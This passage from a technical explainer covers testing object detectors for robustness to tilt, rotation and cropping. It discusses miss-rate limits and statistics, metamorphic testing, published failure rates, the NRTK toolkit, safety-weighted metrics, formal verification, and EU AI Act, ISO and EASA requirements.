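3. Choose labels and a metric. Draw the new boxes from object outlines. Count the people missed at the confidence threshold the vehicle will actually use, and count false alarms separately.
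4. Set the limit before seeing any results. It should follow from how many misses the tracker, the other sensors and the brakes can make up for.
5. Increase the severity in both directions, beyond the range expected in use, and find where the miss rate crosses the limit.
6. Restrict use to the range that passed, with a margin for measurement errors.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the camera or its mount changes.

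The next table gives invented results for a test with 1,000 people at each angle, where the detector may miss at most 5%. The last column gives the highest miss rate that is plausible given the sample size (a one-sided 95% upper bound).

| Tilt | People missed | Miss rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 10° | 26 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 15° | 35 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 20° | 44 | 4.4% | 5.6% |
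| 30° | 110 | 11.0% | 12.7% |

At 20 degrees the measured rate is below 5%, but the true rate may not be, so the detector passes only up to 15 degrees. If the vehicle's tilt sensor can be wrong by 2 degrees, the vehicle should slow down or stop at a reading of 13. The developer could also test the detector on more people at 20 degrees to narrow the uncertainty.

Showing that a detector meets a strict limit on its miss rate takes many test objects. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to be below 5%, n has to be about 3/p. A developer therefore has to test about 300 people without a miss to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Thirty successive video frames of one pedestrian don't count as 30 people, because the frames aren't independent.

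A truncation limit has to be converted into a distance, because a vehicle can't stop operating whenever the frame cuts someone off. The level camera described earlier, 1.2 metres above the road with a 50-degree vertical field of view, shows 80% of a standing person 1.7 metres tall at about 1.8 metres. If the detector needs 80% of the body in view, the vehicle needs another sensor for anyone closer than that. The tester should measure the limit separately for missing legs, a missing head and a missing side, since the same visible share can contain different parts of the body.

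A person's height in the image, in pixels, is h = fH / d, where H is the person's real height, d is their distance from the camera and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a picture 640 pixels high, this camera's focal length is about 686 pixels. If a detector becomes unreliable when people are less than 35 pixels high, its far limit for a person 1.7 metres tall is 686 × 1.7 / 35, or about 33 metres.

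The last step of the procedure matters because retraining can make a detector worse under some conditions. Pettersen and Zhu tested cone detectors that a university racing team had trained on artificial bad weather. The best retrained version raised the average first failure from 83.9% to 89.6%, but every retrained version did worse than the original in snow.

### Checking a detector without labels

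Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's output changes in the right way when its input changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input, only how the two outputs should be related. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, call this relation a necessary property, which means that a violation reveals a fault but passing does not prove that the program is correct.

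Suppose a detector finds a bus in a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high. The box runs from column 100 to 300 and from row 200 to 280. Rotating the picture a quarter turn clockwise moves each point (x, y) to (480 − y, x), so the new box should run from column 200 to 280 and from row 100 to 300. The rule requires the detector to return a "bus" box that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with this one. The detector violates the rule if it returns no box, or only a box labelled "truck".

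At other angles, a practical rule is to use the ellipse box and keep the IoU requirement at 0.5. This rule rejects few correct detections, except those of long diagonal objects.

For cropping, suppose the tester keeps columns 150 to 630 and rows 50 to 410 of the original picture, without enlarging them. The crop removes the left quarter of the bus's box, leaving 75% in view. Subtracting the offsets and clipping the box to the frame gives columns 0 to 150 and rows 150 to 230. If the developer has stated that the detector should find buses with at least 60% in view, it must still return a "bus" here. It must also find any pedestrian whose whole box lies inside the crop, with the box moved 150 pixels left and 50 up. A person with only 20% in view is exempt, so the test should ignore whether the detector finds them.

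The clipped box may be too large for some objects, such as a person with outstretched arms. For these, the rule can require only that the detector predict the right class and a box that stays inside the clipped one.

A test needs to count several results separately. In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues check whether the class stays the same, whether the box stays similar, and whether the detector still finds the object. Their failure rate is the share of tested changed pictures that fail any of these checks. They start only from objects that the detector recognises with a confidence score above 0.7. This avoids a common problem in which the test reports a lost object because its score fell slightly, such as from 0.51 to 0.49.

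Metamorphic tests, like relative mAP, cannot reveal a mistake that the detector makes in both pictures, so even a detector that returns nothing passes. These tests suit a new camera with thousands of unlabelled pictures, but the developer still needs a labelled set to measure how many people the detector misses in unaltered pictures.

### Published failure rates

Spieker and Gotlieb tested an SSD-type detector by applying seven types of change to 5,000 COCO images, including rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction. They counted a failure when an image's AP fell by more than 0.05. Four of the seven changes each caused failures in over 70% of images, and rotation had the highest failure rate.

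Part of that rate may come from the labels. To test the detector, Spieker and Gotlieb used COCO's labels and transformed the boxes along with the picture. If their software drew each new upright box around the rotated old box, instead of around the object itself, even a perfect detector would often have failed. For an elliptical object in a box of 100 by 40, a rotation of 5 degrees would lower a perfect detector's AP from 1 to 0.7, which is six times the allowed drop.

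In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three YOLO11 models that find screws for a robot the Danish Technological Institute is building to open used laptops. They added a faint coloured patch to each picture and used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising patches, to find small ones that caused errors. The patches are not geometric changes, and they are partly adversarial because the search looks for errors.

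*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) tests for a different fault, in which detections depend on features outside the object. The table compares the published rates, including the 13% that Wang reported for inserted objects.

| Study | Detectors | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spieker and Gotlieb | one | AP falls by more than 0.05 | over 70% for four of seven changes |
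| Wang | eight | an inserted object changes other detections | 13% |
| *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* | ten | detection relies on irrelevant features | over 8.5% |
| Isaku and colleagues, random patches | three | missed, misnamed, misplaced or conflicting boxes | 1.5% to 9.9% |
| Isaku and colleagues, searched patches | three | the same | 10.4% to 26.3% |

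The rates are not comparable, because each study defines failure differently and searches for it with different effort. The last two rows show how much the search alone can matter. Spieker and Gotlieb found the same effect with a program that learns which change is most likely to break the detector on a given picture. Randomly chosen changes lowered average precision from 54.3% to 36.3%, while changes chosen by the program lowered it to 23.1%. A developer needs both kinds of test, because random sampling from the expected conditions estimates how often the detector will fail in use, and a search finds weaknesses that the sample may miss.

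Isaku and colleagues took most of their pictures from the detectors' own training data, and on these the searched patches caused failures in 10.4% to 26.3% of cases. On 25 separate pictures, the range was 15.2% to 42.9%. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that testing on training pictures makes a detector look safer than it is.

Isaku and colleagues also graded the changes that did not cause a failure. They counted a shift of more than 0.05 in confidence or IoU as a violation. One model had confidence violations in 17.8% of these cases and IoU violations in 10.5%, though it still found every screw. They leave the choice of threshold to experts in each application. A robot that has to place a screwdriver may need a tighter box than a car that has to stop for a person.

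### NRTK as a working tool

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) provides ready-made parts for such tests. Its perturber alters the picture. A wrapper then passes the altered picture and its labels to an evaluation program, which runs the detector and calculates the metric. The tester repeats this at each severity of alteration and plots the results.

NRTK's example applies 30 rotations from 0 to 360 degrees to its single street picture, and 30 crops that shrink to a quarter of the picture's width and height. AP50 falls below 0.2 at about 30 degrees and returns to 1.0 only at 360 degrees. It reaches zero at a crop of 886 by 498 pixels, which still contains 85% of the 960 by 540 picture. NRTK suggests that the detector is not robust to rotation, and that the crop may have landed on a region with low-confidence detections.

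Another possible cause is that the reference boxes stayed in place, as suspected earlier. According to NRTK's reference page for the wrapper, *MAITEObjectDetectionAugmentation*, it rescales labels when the picture changes size but does not rotate, shift or crop them, which supports this suspicion. A 30-degree turn moves a car that is 200 pixels from the centre by about 104 pixels, so if the boxes did stay in place, even a perfect detector would score close to zero.

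The example's results for resizing support this explanation. Resizing is the only change for which the wrapper adjusts the labels, and AP stayed fairly stable when the image was enlarged, falling much only when the image was shrunk a lot.

One finding does not depend on the position of the boxes. After the picture was rotated and cropped, the detector reported televisions and refrigerators in the street, which it had not done in the original.

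A tester can avoid the label problem by adjusting the boxes before scoring. NRTK's *RandomCropPerturber* page describes a function that crops a picture and adjusts its boxes, so the tester can use it without the wrapper.

Even with correct labels, one picture is only enough to check that the software works. The detector found 23 objects in the example picture. If it found all 23 again after a rotation, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. That figure assumes that the objects are independent, but they share a street, a camera and the same light. The example also tries only one position for each crop size, and a different position might give a different score. A safety test has to run the same procedure on thousands of varied pictures.

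### Counting misses by their consequence

AP gives a pedestrian five metres ahead the same weight as one on a distant pavement. A safety-weighted metric gives more weight to the misses that are more likely to cause harm:

weighted miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the detector missed person i and 0 if it found them, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weights can be based on stopping distance. A vehicle at speed v that reacts after a time t and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 mph, with half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, this is about 20 metres.

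Suppose 20 of 100 pedestrians are within 20 metres and each have a weight of 10, and the other 80 each have a weight of 1. The total weight is 280.

| Detector | Near misses | Far misses | All misses | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 12 | 7.5% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 15.7% |

Detector B misses fewer people overall but is more dangerous by this measure. The weight of 10 is a judgement, and a different weight could reverse the ranking, so the tester should also report the numbers of near and far misses separately.

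Distance is only a rough guide to danger. A person lying in the lane 25 metres ahead may matter more than someone 10 metres away who is walking off along the pavement. A test can instead base its weights on the time until a collision, or measure the effect on driving directly. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) compares the movements that a planning program predicts from the detector's output with those it predicts from the correct labels. A bigger difference gives the detector a worse score. When this metric and standard ones ranked errors differently, people agreed with this metric 79% of the time.

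However, the score depends on the planner. If the vehicle was already about to stop at a red light, missing a pedestrian on the crossing may barely change its plan, even though the same miss at a green light could be fatal. Giving a high weight to every person in or near the vehicle's path is cruder but still penalizes such misses.

### Proving a result for every angle in a range

A test at 10 and 15 degrees leaves every angle in between untested. Formal verification instead calculates limits on the detector's output for the whole range of angles. The verifier computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the image rotates through the range, then carries these limits through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "person" is still above the threshold, no angle in the range can make the detector drop that person because of a low score.

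Suppose a very small network computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, x₁ and x₂. As the picture turns, x₁ varies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The proof succeeds because even the lowest score is above the threshold of 0.25.

With a threshold of 0.55, the check fails, perhaps needlessly. If both pixels get brighter together, the real score never falls below 0.7, but the calculation combined the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, which no single angle produces. Splitting the range of angles in half gives tighter limits. In the first half, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, so the lowest score is 0.6. In the second half it is 0.7. Both are above 0.55, which proves the result. In a large network, the limits widen at every layer, and the number of pieces needed can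 become enormous.

For a detector, the proof must also limit how far the edges of the box can move. If each edge of a 100 by 40 box can move by 5 pixels in either direction, the lowest possible IoU is 0.675, which is enough at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Non-maximum suppression makes the proof harder, because a small change in scores can change which candidate box is kept.

Published proofs mostly cover classifiers. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) verified the robustness of image classifiers to rotations, shifts and changes of size, using pictures of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million input values, compared with 784 for a grey picture of 28 by 28.

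A statistical method can provide guarantees for larger networks. The classifier decides by a vote over many randomly altered copies of the picture, and the guarantee holds with a high stated probability instead of certainty. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) used this method in *TSS* to guarantee correct answers for 30.4% of ImageNet test photographs at every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. The method gave no guarantee for the rest, but the classifier would not necessarily fail on all of them.

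*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate limits on a detector's IoU. Its tests used handwritten digits and runways seen from a landing aircraft. None of these three results covers a full-size detector over a range of rotations. A proof also applies only to the pictures the tester verified and to changes that a formula can describe, so it does not cover a pedestrian in a new picture, or one who has turned to face another direction.

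### What the law and the standards require

The main European rules and international standards require developers to choose and justify suitable limits for geometric robustness. None sets a specific figure, such as a minimum recall at a 20-degree tilt. Pettersen and Zhu describe a similar gap for weather, where few governments specify quantitative benchmarks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings, for example through backup systems.

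Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The postponement needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a developer should check which dates are in force.

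Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise when a road vehicle's system works as designed but is not capable enough. A typical case is a detector that misses an overturned truck. Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that can trigger such behaviour, set acceptance criteria, and work to reduce the risk from situations they have not yet thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in vehicles, including how to choose training data and how to argue that a model is safe enough. A developer could use the measured limits for tilt and truncation as evidence under both.

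In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work together with them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the model stays stable and robust within them. For a camera on an aircraft, those conditions would include the bank angles at which the system has to work. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.
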